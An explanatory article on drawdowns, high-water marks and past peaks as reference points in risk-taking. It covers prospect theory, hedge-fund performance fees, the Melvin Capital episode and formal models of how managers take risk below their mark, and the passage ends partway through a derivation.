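# High-water marks, drawdowns and past peaks as reference points in risk-taking

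## Peaks, drawdowns and reference points: the basic ideas

The peak of an account, a fund or a share price is the highest value it has reached. Many people who handle money measure results against that peak rather than against the starting value. Hedge fund investors commonly pay their manager a performance fee, a share of the profits, only when the fund rises above its previous peak. Trading firms close accounts that fall too far below their peak. Private investors remember what a share was once worth and hesitate to sell it for less, and some engineers who train programs to trade include the fall from the peak in the program's objective. In each case, a person or a program has to choose how much risk to take while below an earlier peak. The question is whether being below it leads them to take more risk or less.

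Almost everyone who invests for long will at some point hold an investment worth less than its past peak. *Drawdowns and Recoveries* (2025), by the investment group Counterpoint Global, notes that even the best investments fall far from their peaks. It quotes Charlie Munger, the former vice chairman of Berkshire Hathaway, who thought it natural for a long-term shareholder to see a holding's quoted value drop by half.

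### Measuring the fall

Take an account that opens at 100 and stands at 120, 90, 108, 160 and 128 at the end of the next five months.

| Month | Value | Peak so far | Ratio to peak | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 120 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 3 | 108 | 120 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 128 | 160 | 0.80 | 20% |

These definitions follow Hsieh (2026), *On Control of Drawdown*. The peak, or running maximum, is the largest value up to and including the current month. The drawdown is the fall from the peak to the current value, as a fraction of the peak. The ratio to peak, X, is the current value divided by the peak, so the drawdown is 1 − X. The maximum drawdown is the largest drawdown over the whole period, which here is the 25% in month 2.

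In money, the largest drawdown came later, in month 5, when the account was 32 below its peak, compared with 30 in month 2. The two measures can differ much more than this. *On Inefficiency of Markowitz-Style Investment Strategies When Drawdown is Important* (2017) gives an example in which an account falls from 3 to 0.5, a drawdown of 83%, long before its largest fall in money, which is 4.5. Drawdowns are usually measured in percentages because percentages account for the size of the bets.

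Drawdown also depends on the order of gains and losses, while the final value does not. The account lost 25% in one month and 20% in another. Had those months been consecutive, with the winning months unchanged, the account would still have finished at 128, but its maximum drawdown would have been 40%. Drawdown depends, too, on how often the account is valued. According to the eCFR, the online federal code, US rules for commodity pools (funds that gather investors' money to trade futures) define the "worst peak-to-valley draw-down" by month-end values and require pools to disclose it for the past five calendar years and the current year to date. A plunge that reverses within the month does not affect that figure.

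Returning to a peak takes a larger percentage gain than the percentage lost, because the gain starts from a smaller base. After falling 20% from 160 to 128, the account needs a 25% gain to reach 160 again. In general, a drawdown of d needs a gain of d/(1 − d), which is 11% after a fall of 10%, 100% after a fall of 50%, and 400% after a fall of 80%. At a steady 5% a year, an account that is down 20% needs about four and a half years to recover, and one that is down 50% needs about fourteen. A manager who is down 50% with two years left can see that no cautious plan will recover the loss, though that doesn't make a risky bet any better than it was before.

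### Gains and losses from a reference point

This arithmetic measures the size of a drawdown but doesn't explain how people respond to it. The best-known account of that response is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect Theory* as a description of how people actually choose under risk. Its central claim is that people weigh gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than their final wealth.

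Two of their problems isolate the effect. In the first, 70 people imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. A median family then had about 3,000 a month. The certain 500 was chosen by 84%. In the second, 68 other people imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% gambled. Both problems offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, and differ only in the starting point from which gains and losses are counted.

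These were hypothetical choices by students and university staff, a weakness that Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman replied that paying people according to their choices had not changed the main findings. The same paper put numbers on the theory. From the choices of 25 graduate students they estimated a value function, a curve that turns a gain or loss x into a felt value v:

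- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs a little more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent 0.88 makes the curve flatten with distance from the reference point on either side. A second gain of 10 adds less value than the first, so the curve is concave for gains, and someone with this curve prefers a sure gain to a gamble with the same average. A second loss of 10 also hurts less than the first, so the curve is convex for losses, and the same person prefers a gamble to a sure loss equal to its average.

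### A share bought at 80 that once stood at 100

Suppose an investor bought a share at 80, and its price rose to a peak of 100 before falling to 90. The investor can sell and have 90 for certain, or hold on for an even chance of 80 or 100. Both options average 90. The value function gives the following results for three possible reference points, using the stated probabilities without adjustment.

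| Reference point | Value of a sure 90 | Value of an even chance of 80 or 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, the purchase price | 7.6 | 7.0 | sell |
| 90, today's price | 0 | −4.7 | sell |
| 100, the peak | −17.1 | −15.7 | hold |

The share, the odds and the owner's wealth are the same in every row. If the owner measures from 80, selling locks in a gain of 10, which the owner prefers to an even chance of gaining 20 or nothing. If the owner measures from 100, selling locks in a loss of 10, while the gamble offers an even chance of erasing that loss.

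In the last row, the curvature alone determines the choice. Loss aversion has no effect there because both options involve only losses, so the factor 2.25 multiplies both and cancels. Loss aversion decides the choice only in the middle row, where the gamble mixes a gain with a loss, and it favors the cautious option.

The tilt towards risk is also small. An owner who counts from 100 would refuse a sure 90 in place of the gamble but accept about 90.90, and would still choose the gamble over the sure 90 if the chance of reaching 100 fell from 50% to 46%. The owner will therefore accept slightly unfair bets but not very unfair ones.

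The example leaves out how people distort probabilities, giving too much weight to small ones and too little to moderate and large ones. At even odds this strengthens both preferences that depend on curvature, but with rare events it can reverse them. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects treated a 50% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $42 for certain, so they would rather gamble than pay the average loss of $50. But they treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8, so they would have paid more than the average loss of $5 to avoid it. An owner below the peak may therefore hold on for a recovery and still buy protection against a crash.

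### What is special about a peak

In prospect theory, the reference point is usually what a person owns now, not a past peak. But Kahneman and Tversky allowed for exceptions, one of which closely resembles a drawdown. A person who has just lost 2,000 in a venture must choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. Someone who has "not made peace with his losses" sees this as a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even, and is more likely to gamble. In support, they cited the finding that bettors turn to long shots as the racing day goes on. As a remedy, they suggested stating the problem in terms of total wealth.

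Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues (2025) found in *At the Top of the Mind* that the peak price matters as a reference point for owners of shares and houses, alongside the purchase price.

If the peak is the reference point, it can rise but never fall, so the holder is always level with it or below it. An investor who measures from the purchase price may see a gain for years, but one who measures from the peak has no such period, because each new high immediately becomes the level from which the next dip counts as a loss. For example, if an account goes from 100 to 160 and back to 128, its owner has made 28% but can still feel 32 short of the peak.

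The value function favours risk only at some distances below the peak. Suppose the peak is 100 and the owner is offered an even chance of gaining or losing 10. At 100 the owner refuses, because the possible loss weighs more than the equal gain. At 95 the owner still refuses, because half of the possible gain lies above the peak, where gains count for less. At 90 the owner accepts and would pay 0.90 for the bet, but at 50 would pay only about 0.12. On these numbers, the appetite for a given bet is strongest where winning it would just restore the peak.

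A decision-maker who foresees the ratchet may also hesitate to set a new high. *Optimal Consumption with Loss Aversion and Reference to Past Spending Maximum* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2021) derives the best plan for an agent who judges its spending against a fixed fraction of the most it has ever spent, using the same S-shaped curve. The agent chooses how much to spend and how to divide its wealth between a safe and a risky asset. Under the best plan, it never spends a positive amount below the reference level. When wealth runs short, it stops spending and leaves the money invested until it can afford to spend above that level again. This theorem assumes the agent's preferences and isn't evidence that people share them, but it shows how abruptly behaviour can change when the objective includes a past maximum.

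### Payment, closure and comparison

So far, the peak has affected decisions only through the owner's own thinking. It can also affect them through a contract that pays for new highs or a rule that penalizes a fall from the high. A hedge-fund manager may be subject to all three influences at once, and they may lead to different choices.

Suppose a manager runs the account that has fallen from 160 to 128, and earns 20% of any profit above 160. The manager can take a gamble with one chance in ten of lifting the account to 200 and nine chances in ten of dropping it to 100. Its average outcome is 110, less than the current 128, so the investors should reject it. The manager would earn a fee of 8 at 200 and nothing at 128 or 100, so the gamble brings an average fee of 0.8, while doing nothing brings zero. If the manager cares only about fees and there is no later period, the manager gambles.

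If a rule also closes the account once it falls 30% below its peak, to 112, the gamble ends in closure nine times in ten. The manager should refuse it if keeping the job is worth over about 0.9 more than the outside payoff, which is what the manager can expect after the account is closed. The rule also discourages smaller risks. The cushion, the amount by which the account exceeds the lowest value allowed, was 48 at the peak and is 16 now. A manager who keeps positions in proportion to the cushion has therefore cut them by two thirds after a fall of only 20%. Hsieh proves that any strategy guaranteed to stay within such a limit must size its positions by the cushion in this way.

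An owner with no fee and no closure rule, who only compares 128 with the old peak of 160, would also turn down the gamble. The value function gives the sure shortfall of 32 a score of about −47 and the gamble a score of about −72. Comparison with a past peak makes nearly fair bets attractive, but this bet is far from fair.

Formal models of hedge funds show the same conflict between earning fees and avoiding closure. In *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, a manager who earns a yearly fee on assets and a fee on new highs holds more in shares the further the fund is below its old high. When the model includes closure after a large drawdown, the proportion held in risky assets either falls as the fund drops further below its high, or rises at first and then falls. Drechsler (2014), in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, also finds that a manager who falls further behind may respond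 by "derisking" or "gambling". Which is better for the manager depends partly on how strict investors are about dismissal.

De-risking means cutting exposure as losses mount. The opposite, gambling for resurrection, means raising risk after losses, even at poor odds, because only a large win can restore the old position. Economists have used the phrase to describe American savings and loan institutions of the 1980s, many of which bought riskier assets as their net worth shrank while federal insurance covered their deposits. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied it to heads of state and foreign intervention. The gamble is tempting in such cases because somebody else bears the loss if it fails. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* explains that in a hedge fund the investors bear that loss, while a win moves the manager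 further from dismissal.

Gambling for resurrection may be less common than its memorable name makes it seem. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) examined American banks in financial distress in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that they reduced risk by slowing their lending, issuing new shares and cutting dividends. The banks did this to a similar extent in both periods even though the regulations differed a good deal, so pressure from regulators is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

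## The hedge-fund performance fee with a high-water mark

Hedge-fund managers usually earn two fees. The management fee is a yearly percentage of the fund's assets, due whatever the result. The performance fee applies only to gains above the fund's past peak, which is called its high-water mark.

Hedge funds traditionally charged a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee, and only the performance fee has stayed close to its traditional rate. Among funds that the offshore law firm Maples Group helped to launch in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, most management fees were below 2%, while 20% was still the most common performance fee, according to the firm's *Cayman Islands Hedge Fund Trends*. The performance fee averaged 18.93% in Seward & Kissel's *2025 Edition of the New Manager Hedge Fund Study*, a law firm's survey of its American clients' new funds.

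The balance between the management fee and the performance fee can change greatly from one year to the next. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998), in *High Water Marks*, give the example of George Soros's Quantum Fund, which charged 1% of assets and 20% of new profits. In 1995 the fund made 49% before fees and its manager earned an estimated $393 million, mostly from the performance fee. In 1996 it lost 1.5%, and the manager earned only the 1% management fee, or $54 million.

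### One fund over four years

The fund usually sets aside the performance fee each month, and the manager collects it at the end of the year or quarter. If the fund is then above its mark, the manager takes a percentage of the excess and the mark moves up to the new high. If the fund is below its mark, the manager takes no performance fee and the mark stays where it was, but the manager never refunds an earlier fee.

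Suppose a fund opens at 100 and ends the next four years at 120, 90, 110 and 130. The table compares a 20% fee with a high-water mark to a 20% fee on each year's profit, regardless of earlier losses. For simplicity, the investor pays the fees from a separate account, so they don't reduce the fund's value.

| Year | Value at year-end | Mark at start of year | Fee with high-water mark | Fee with yearly reset |
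|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 90 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 120 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 130 | 120 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | | 6 | 12 |

Over the four years the fund makes 30. The investor pays a performance fee of 6 (20% of the gain) with the mark, and 12 (40%) with a yearly reset. The extra 6 is the fee on the 30 that the fund lost in year 2 and then made back. A management fee of 1.5% of each year's opening value would add 6.3 in either case, so even in this profitable fund the manager would earn slightly more from the management fee than from a performance fee with a mark.

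The fee also depends on how often the manager collects it. Suppose a fund rises from 100 to 110 by June and is back at 100 in December. If the manager collects yearly, the investor owes no performance fee. If the manager collects every six months, the investor pays 2 in June and doesn't get it back.

Investors who enter at different times have different marks. Someone who buys in at 90 at the end of year 2 has a mark of 90. In year 3 the newcomer pays a fee of 4 on the rise to 110, while the original investor earns the same return and pays nothing. Funds commonly handle this by issuing a new series of shares at each entry date, with its own mark. Maples Group reports that this is now the most common method and that only 3% of the 2025 launches used the main alternative, equalisation. A fund can therefore be below the peak for some of its money and at a new high for the rest, which reduces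 the effect of a drawdown on its manager's pay.

When an investor withdraws a quarter of a holding, the fund normally lowers the mark on it by a quarter too, so that the withdrawal doesn't count as a loss. Many funds add a hurdle, a minimum return that the fund must earn before the manager can take a performance fee. Seward & Kissel found hurdles in about 44% of the 2025 funds. Most were "hard" hurdles, where the manager shares only in the profit above the minimum. A few funds have a modified mark, which allows a partial fee while the fund is still below its old peak. Maples Group found one in 3% of its clients' funds with a performance fee.

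### What the fees are worth

A performance fee with a high-water mark works much like an option, a contract that pays out only if a price passes a set level. Goetzmann and colleagues used option-pricing methods to calculate what all future fees are worth when an investor enters a fund. They assumed that the fund's value moves randomly and that its volatility, the typical size of its yearly swings, is constant. They also assumed that investors withdraw a constant proportion of their money each year and may withdraw everything if the fund falls to a set fraction of its mark.

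Without that exit rule, the value of the future performance fees is

P = A × H × X^γ, where A = k / [(1 + k)γ − 1].

Here H is the high-water mark in dollars, X is the ratio of the fund's current value to the mark, and k is the performance fee rate. A is the value of future performance fees, per dollar in the fund, when the fund is at its mark. X^γ is the value today of a dollar received when the fund next regains the mark. The exponent γ depends on volatility, the interest rate, the management fee and withdrawals. In one of the paper's main cases, volatility is 15%, the interest rate is 5%, the management fee is 1.5% and withdrawals are 5% a year. γ is then about 2.1, and A is 0.131 with a 20% performance fee.

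For a fund with a high-water mark of 100, the manager's future performance fees are worth 13.1 when the fund is at 100, 8.2 when it is at 80 and 3.0 when it is at 50. Their value falls much faster than the investors' money, by more than a third in a 20% drawdown and by over three quarters in a 50% drawdown.

Adding the management fee raises the total to about a third of the amount invested. That figure depends heavily on how soon investors leave, as these values for 5% yearly withdrawals show.

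| When investors leave altogether | Fees as share of investment, volatility 15% | Fees as share of investment, volatility 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No exit rule | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| At half the mark | 29.6% | 23.3% |
| At 80% of the mark | 8.8% | 5.6% |

Goetzmann and colleagues suspected that many investors would leave after a fall of 15% to 25%, so the bottom row is the best guide to the cost of a single fund. The middle row is closer to the cost for someone who moves from one hedge fund to another. They conclude that a cost of 10% to 20% of the investment is probably more representative than a third. A manager could justify that cost by beating the market by about three percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk.

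All these figures are for a fixed level of risk, but a manager can change the risk after a loss. This matters because, in the table, higher volatility raises the value of the fees if investors never leave in response to losses and lowers it if they do. In an extension in which investors leave when the fund falls to half its high-water mark, the fees are worth most if the manager cuts volatility from 15% to 8.6% once the fund is below 75% of the mark.

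### Why managers offer a mark

A mark protects investors from paying twice for the same gain, but a lower percentage fee could save them a similar amount. Aragon and Qian (2006), in *The Role of High-water Marks in Hedge Fund Compensation*, argue that the mark is useful because investors can't tell good managers from weak ones in advance. In their model, a fund lasts two periods, and a better manager has a higher chance of a gain in each. If investors knew every manager's chances, no manager would want a mark. Each could set a percentage that left investors just willing to stay after either a gain or a loss, and adding a mark would mean this no longer held in both cases.

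When investors don't know how skilled a manager is, the mark helps because it costs weak managers a larger share of their expected fees. Suppose that every good year earns the same fee, a good year exactly makes up for a bad one, and investors stay for two years. The manager then loses a fee to the mark only if a good year follows a bad one. A manager with a 70% chance of a good year loses 15% of expected fees, and one with a 55% chance loses 22.5%. That loss may be enough to deter the weaker manager from starting a fund if they have a decent job elsewhere.

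Investors who can leave after a bad year also discourage weak managers. A lockup removes that threat by barring withdrawals for a set period, so Aragon and Qian expected funds with lockups to use marks more often. In their data on 5,699 funds from 1994 to 2005, funds with a one-year lockup were 15% to 22% more likely to have a mark. Marks were also more common where the management firm had a short record. Both patterns fit the theory but support it only indirectly, because people whom a mark deterred from starting a fund don't appear in any database. The 2006 draft also contradicts itself on performance. Funds with a mark did worse on average according to its abstract, but better according to its introduction.

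In that sample 68% of funds had a high-water mark, and the share among new funds rose from 49% in 1994 to 94% in 2005. In Aragon and Qian's model, the mark is informative to investors even when every fund has one, because it keeps the weakest managers out of the business.

High-water marks have remained close to universal. Every fund with a performance fee in Seward & Kissel's *New Manager Hedge Fund Study* (2024), which covers 2023 launches, had some form of mark. In the newest figures, from Maples Group, about 90% of funds with a performance fee that opened between January 2024 and September 2025 had one. Both sources cover only the law firms' own clients, but they leave little doubt that a mark is normal.

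Funds are also commonly below their high-water marks. *Pricing performance*, an article by the data company With Intelligence, reports that only 18% of active funds were at their high-water mark in September 2023. The other 82% were probably not earning performance fees at the time, although some may have been earning them from newer investors with lower individual marks.

### Losses that investors never recover

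In the four-year example, the high-water mark saved the investor 6 only because the investor stayed in the fund. At the end of year 2, the fund was at 90 and the investor had paid a fee of 4 despite being down 10 since the start. But the next 30 of gains would be free of performance fees, which at a 20% rate could save the investor up to 6. Finance researchers call this a fee credit.

Suppose the investor instead moves the 90 to another fund, which then has the same two good years. The new fund sets its mark at 90 and charges 8 on the rise to 130, whereas the old fund would have charged 2. The investor pays 12 over the four years, the same as with a yearly reset.

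An investor who leaves a fund below its high-water mark loses the credit for past losses, which can cost enough to keep the money with a worse manager. Goetzmann and colleagues consider an investor who has $70 million in a fund whose mark is $100 million and could move to a manager who is better by half a percentage point a year. They calculate that the investment is worth $70.40 million if it stays and $70.11 million if it moves, because the new manager would charge a performance fee on the recovery. If the investor could take the old mark along, the investment would be worth $73.3 million after the move.

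Many investors leave anyway. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, estimated what investors in 5,917 hedge funds paid between 1995 and 2016. The average performance fee in the contracts, weighted by assets, was 19.0%, but investors paid $113.3 billion on combined profits of $228.2 billion, or 49.6%. Profits here are gains after management fees and above a short-term interest rate.

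| | Performance fees as share of profits |
|---|---|
| Fees on profits that funds did not later lose | 19.1% |
| Effect of unrecovered losses, which reduce combined profits | +15.3 points |
| Past fees on later losses: investors who left below the mark | +8.4 points |
| Past fees on later losses: funds that closed below the mark | +5.4 points |
| Past fees on later losses: funds still open below the mark | +1.4 points |
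| Total | 49.6% |

The largest addition, 15.3 points, arises because a mark applies to one fund at a time, so losses in one fund can't reduce the fee in another. If one fund gains 30 and another loses 20, an investor in both has made 10 but owes the first manager 6, which is 20% of that fund's gain and 60% of the investor's. This can happen even if no manager collects a fee on profits that later disappear. When investors leave or funds close below the mark, investors lose the protection their contracts promised, which adds another 13.8 points.

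Ben-David and colleagues estimate the lost fee credits at $49.9 billion, about 44% of all performance fees paid. About half disappeared when investors withdrew and half when funds closed. Investors would not have saved the full amount by staying, because many of these funds would probably never have regained their marks. But leaving didn't bring better returns on average, since funds did slightly better after quarters in which investors withdrew money than after quarters in which they added it.

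Funds at least 10% below their high-water mark were also much more likely to disappear from the databases, leaving at a rate of 7% to 9% a quarter, compared with about 3% or less for funds above their mark. The study treats these departures as closures.

The 49.6% is an estimate. Funds report returns after fees, so the researchers had to infer the fees from those returns and assume which investors left first. They report that reasonable changes to their assumptions made little difference. The result depends more on the period. By the end of 2008, the funds had lost a combined $1.3 billion since 1995 while collecting nearly $51.9 billion in performance fees. With no overall profit, the ratio of fees to profits wasn't meaningful again until markets recovered. Still, 49.6% is so far above 19% that it seems safe to conclude that the mark protects an investor in one fund much better than it protects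 hedge-fund investors as a group.

### Melvin Capital's attempt to start again

Managers earn no performance fee while their fund is below its high-water mark. Goetzmann and colleagues remarked that managers far below the mark would prefer to close the fund and open a new one with a fresh mark, if they could persuade anyone to invest. Gabe Plotkin, the founder of the New York hedge fund Melvin Capital, tried something close to this in April 2022.

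Melvin had returned about 30% a year from its start at the end of 2014 through 2020, as Parmar reported in *Once high-flying hedge fund Melvin Capital to liquidate funds after huge losses* (2022). In January 2021, small investors organised on Reddit and bid up the shares of GameStop, a struggling retailer that Melvin had bet against. The fund lost 55%. It made back part of this and ended the year down 39%, then lost more than 23% in the first four months of 2022.

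Axios' *Melvin Capital rethinks fees as "tone deaf" plan falls flat* (2022) put Melvin's loss since the beginning of 2021 at about 52%. A fund must gain about 108% to recover from that. Even if Melvin had returned to its old pace of 30% a year, investors who were in the fund at its peak would have paid no performance fee for nearly three years.

Plotkin proposed to wind up the fund by the end of June and open a new one on July 1 with whatever money investors chose to leave in. According to *Melvin Capital Considers Scrapping Current Fund to Start a New One* (2022), the new fund would have charged performance fees from the start, without Plotkin first having to recover investors' losses. The fees would have let him pay his 30 investment professionals without using his own money. The new fund would also have been smaller, capped at about $5 billion, compared with the $8.7 billion that Melvin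 then managed.

Under the old mark, an investor who had 100 in the fund at the start of 2021 and now had 48 would owe no performance fee on the next 52 of gains. At the common 20% rate, the new fund would have charged 10.4 on the same gains. Some investors were furious, and Plotkin withdrew the plan within days and apologised. The plan had some justification, since a fund that can't pay bonuses may lose the people who could recover its losses, but investors would have borne the whole cost of keeping them.

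On May 18, Plotkin told investors that he would close Melvin and return their money, which totaled $7.8 billion at the end of April. The Wealth Advisor observed that this freed about 40 employees from working below the high-water mark. The investors who had refused to give up their fee credits in April lost them a month later, because a manager can close a fund rather than keep working without a performance fee.

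Instead of closing a fund that is far below its high-water mark, a manager can keep it open and change how much risk it takes. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024) found that funds below their marks raised their volatility relative to their peers.

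## The risk level that pays a manager best below the high-water mark

Suppose a fund stands at 80, its high-water mark is 100 and the performance fee is 20%. The manager has one more year and can choose between two trades. The cautious trade gains 5% for certain, which takes the fund to 84 and earns no performance fee. The risky trade has a 25% chance of gaining 60% and a 75% chance of losing 25%, so the fund ends at either 128 or 60. The average outcome of the risky trade is 77, 3 less than the fund has now and 7 less than it would have after the cautious trade. But at 128 the manager collects 20% of 28, or 5.6, so the risky trade earns an average fee of 1.4.

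A manager who cares only about this year's performance fee therefore takes the bet, at the investors' expense.

The example covers only one year. But a manager who expects to run the fund for longer has a good deal to lose if it falls to 60, because it must then gain more before the manager earns any later fee. Economists' answers about which risk level pays a manager best range from unlimited risk to none, depending on when the contract ends, when investors close the fund and what the manager can earn afterwards.

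### A fee that depends on one date

Carpenter (2000) worked out the best plan for a manager whose pay depends on the fund's value on a single future date. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of NYU Stern teaching slides, explains the solution. The manager receives a fixed amount plus a share of any value above a benchmark, and can trade continuously until that date. Carpenter assumed that the manager is risk-averse, so they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Even so, the best plan leaves the fund either well above the benchmark or worth zero on the final date.

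Suppose the manager has 1 outside the fund, earns 20% of everything above 100, and values total wealth by its square root. The manager ends up with 1 whether the fund finishes at 100 or at zero. Because money left in a losing fund earns the manager nothing, the manager does better to give it up in the bad outcomes and use it to pay for larger gains in the good ones. With these numbers, the manager should never plan to finish between zero and about 245, because any result in that range is worth less to the manager than a lottery between zero and 245 with the same average.

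Under this plan, the manager raises the share of the fund in risky assets as the fund's value falls, and that share grows without limit as the value approaches zero. When the fund is far above the benchmark, the manager holds roughly the constant share they would choose for their own money.

Even in this model, an option-like fee doesn't always increase risk. A manager with a larger share of the profits chooses a less volatile fund, because their pay already swings more with each change in its value. Close to the final date, a manager who is ahead may take less risk than they would with their own money. As the final date gets further away, the share of the fund that the manager puts in risky assets at the start approaches the ordinary constant share.

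Recent models with a final date give similar results. *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint* (2026) studies a company manager who holds stock options and also chooses how hard to work. Without a limit on risk, the company's value ends either above the price at which the options start to pay or at zero. In Liu and Shen's *PSAHARA Utility Family* (2024), a fund manager invests heavily in risky assets just below the benchmark, then moves most of the fund into the riskless asset once the fund reaches it.

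Hodder and Jackwerth (2007), in *Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management*, modelled a manager's risk-taking over one year and over several. With a one-year horizon, risk varied dramatically with the fund's value. With further yearly evaluations, a manager whose fund did reasonably well soon took more moderate risks. But the manager could also choose to shut the fund down, and risk still rose as the fund neared the value at which that would happen, even with several years left. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* reports that a multi-year model is consistent with the behaviour of real funds.

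### A fee with no final date

A high-water mark contract normally has no final date. It resembles a long series of options, each with a higher bar than the last.

Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-Water Marks: High Risk Appetites?*, found the best plan for a manager below the high-water mark. Their manager is risk-neutral, caring only about the average amount of future fees, and so has no aversion to gambling. Even so, the manager keeps a constant share of the fund in risky assets rather than betting without limit, whether the fund is at its mark or far below it. Panageas and Westerfield concluded that an option-like fee leads to risk-seeking only when combined with a limited horizon.

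This is because a loss now reduces the value of all later fees. In their model, that value is proportional to H × X^η, where H and X are as in the formula of Goetzmann and colleagues and η is between 0 and 1. Because η is below 1, the value rises more and more slowly as X increases, so a fall in X lowers it by more than an equal rise would raise it.

The bet at the start of this section looks much worse on these terms. If η is 0.9, a loss that takes the fund from 80 to 60 reduces the value of the manager's future fees by 23%. If the bet wins, the immediate and later fees are together worth 53% more than the future fees were before the bet. The chance of losing is three in four, so the bet reduces the value of the manager's prospects by about 4% on average. It reduces the fund's average value by 3.75%, so the manager's interests are now close to the investors', and the manager turns the bet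 down.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions that investors never close the fund because of losses and that the manager has nothing to gain by leaving.

### Drechsler's formula

Drechsler added fund closure and an outside payoff to the same problem. His manager is risk-neutral and divides the fund between one risky asset and cash, with no limit on borrowing. All investors share a single mark. They close the fund if its value falls to a fraction C of that mark, and the manager receives an outside payoff, such as the value of starting another fund. Drechsler assumes this payoff is proportional to the old mark, since the manager of a large fund probably has better opportunities elsewhere.

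After a loss, the manager has two opposing reasons to change course. The next performance fee is further away, which favours taking more risk to reach it sooner. The termination threshold is also closer, which favours taking less. The solution combines them in one formula for exposure, the share of the fund in the risky asset:

exposure = [(X − D0)/X] × (µ − r)/[σ²(1 − η)]

The symbols have these meanings:

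- X is the fund's value divided by its mark.
- µ is the risky asset's average yearly return, r is the interest rate on cash and σ is the asset's volatility.
- η equals a/(a + ω). Here ω is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest rate divided by volatility, or (µ − r)/σ.
- a is the rate at which the manager's future in the fund loses value. It is the sum of the manager's own yearly discount rate, the rate at which investors withdraw money, the management fee rate and the yearly chance that the fund closes for unrelated reasons, minus the interest rate.
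- D0 is a constant that determines how exposure changes with the fund's distance from its mark.

The second part of the formula sets the general level of risk, which doesn't change as the fund rises or falls. This level is high when η is close to 1, which happens when the manager is impatient, investors withdraw quickly or the available trades are poor. In all three cases the future is worth little compared with the next fee, so η has some of the effect that the final date has in Carpenter's model.

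The value of D0 depends mainly on the termination threshold C and the outside payoff. Let g be the outside payoff as a fraction of what the job is worth to the manager when the fund is at its mark. The full expression is

D0 = C − (1 − C)(g − D2)^(1/η) / [(1 − D2)^(1/η) − (g − D2)^(1/η)].

D2 is the "inside payoff", measured on the same scale as g. It is the value of the management fees the manager expects to earn in the fund, plus the value of the outside payoff if the fund closes for unrelated reasons. If D2 is larger than g, the manager does not want to be dismissed, and D0 equals C.

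Without a management fee or unrelated closures, D2 is zero and the expression reduces to

D0 = (C − q)/(1 − q), where q = g^(1/η).

If the manager would get nothing after dismissal, q is zero and D0 equals C. A better outside payoff raises q and lowers D0. When g reaches C^η, D0 is zero, and with a still better payoff it is negative. A stricter threshold, meaning a higher C, raises D0.

The table gives the first part of the formula, (X − D0)/X, for three values of D0.

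| D0 | At the mark (X = 1) | 10% below (X = 0.9) | 20% below (X = 0.8) | 30% below (X = 0.7) | Response to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.222 | 0.125 | 0 | de-risking |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant exposure |
| −0.05 | 1.050 | 1.056 | 1.063 | 1.071 | gambling |

The first row describes a manager who has no outside payoff and whose investors close the fund after a 30% drawdown. Even at the mark, this manager takes less than a third of the risk taken by the manager in the second row, and holds only cash by the time the fund reaches the threshold. The second row is Panageas and Westerfield's result. A manager facing the 30% closure rule would also behave as in the second row if η were 0.9 and the outside payoff were worth about 73% as much as the job. If the payoff were worth half as much as the job, D0 would be 0.44, and the manager would cut exposure by about a third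 between the mark and the threshold.

Multiplying exposure by the fund's value gives the amount of money in the risky asset, which is a constant multiple of the difference between the fund's value and D0 × H. The manager therefore behaves as if the fund had a floor at D0 times its mark, and invests in proportion to the cushion above it. With no outside payoff, this imagined floor is the real termination threshold, and the rule has the same form as the one Hsieh derived for accounts with a drawdown limit. A good outside payoff lowers the imagined floor, and the manager gambles only if that floor falls below zero.

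Drechsler's first numerical illustration shows how sharply a manager can cut risk as losses grow. Investors close the fund at 60% of its mark, and the manager's outside payoff is worth 35% of the job. The risky asset returns 7% a year on average with volatility of 16%, the interest rate is 1%, and the discount rate and the withdrawal rate are both 3%. These figures make η about 0.42 and D0 about 0.57. Under the formula, the manager invests 174% of the fund in the risky asset at the mark, borrowing the difference. That share falls to 118% after a 20% drawdown, 77% after a 30% drawdown and 23% just before closure.

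### How much gambling the formula allows

In the table, gambling appears much milder than de-risking. This difference comes from the model rather than the values chosen, because a solution exists only if the manager's expected fees are finite, and that condition limits how far D0 can fall below zero.

When the fund is at its mark, the job is worth β1 × H, where

β1 = k/[G′(1) × (1 + k) − 1].

Here k is the performance fee rate. The function G(X) gives the value of the job at each X as a fraction of its value at the mark, and G′(1) is its slope there. The value is finite and positive only if G′(1) × (1 + k) is greater than 1. With D2 at zero, G(X) is [(X − D0)/(1 − D0)]^η, whose slope at the mark is η/(1 − D0). The condition is therefore

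η(1 + k)/(1 − D0) > 1, or −D0 < η(1 + k) − 1.

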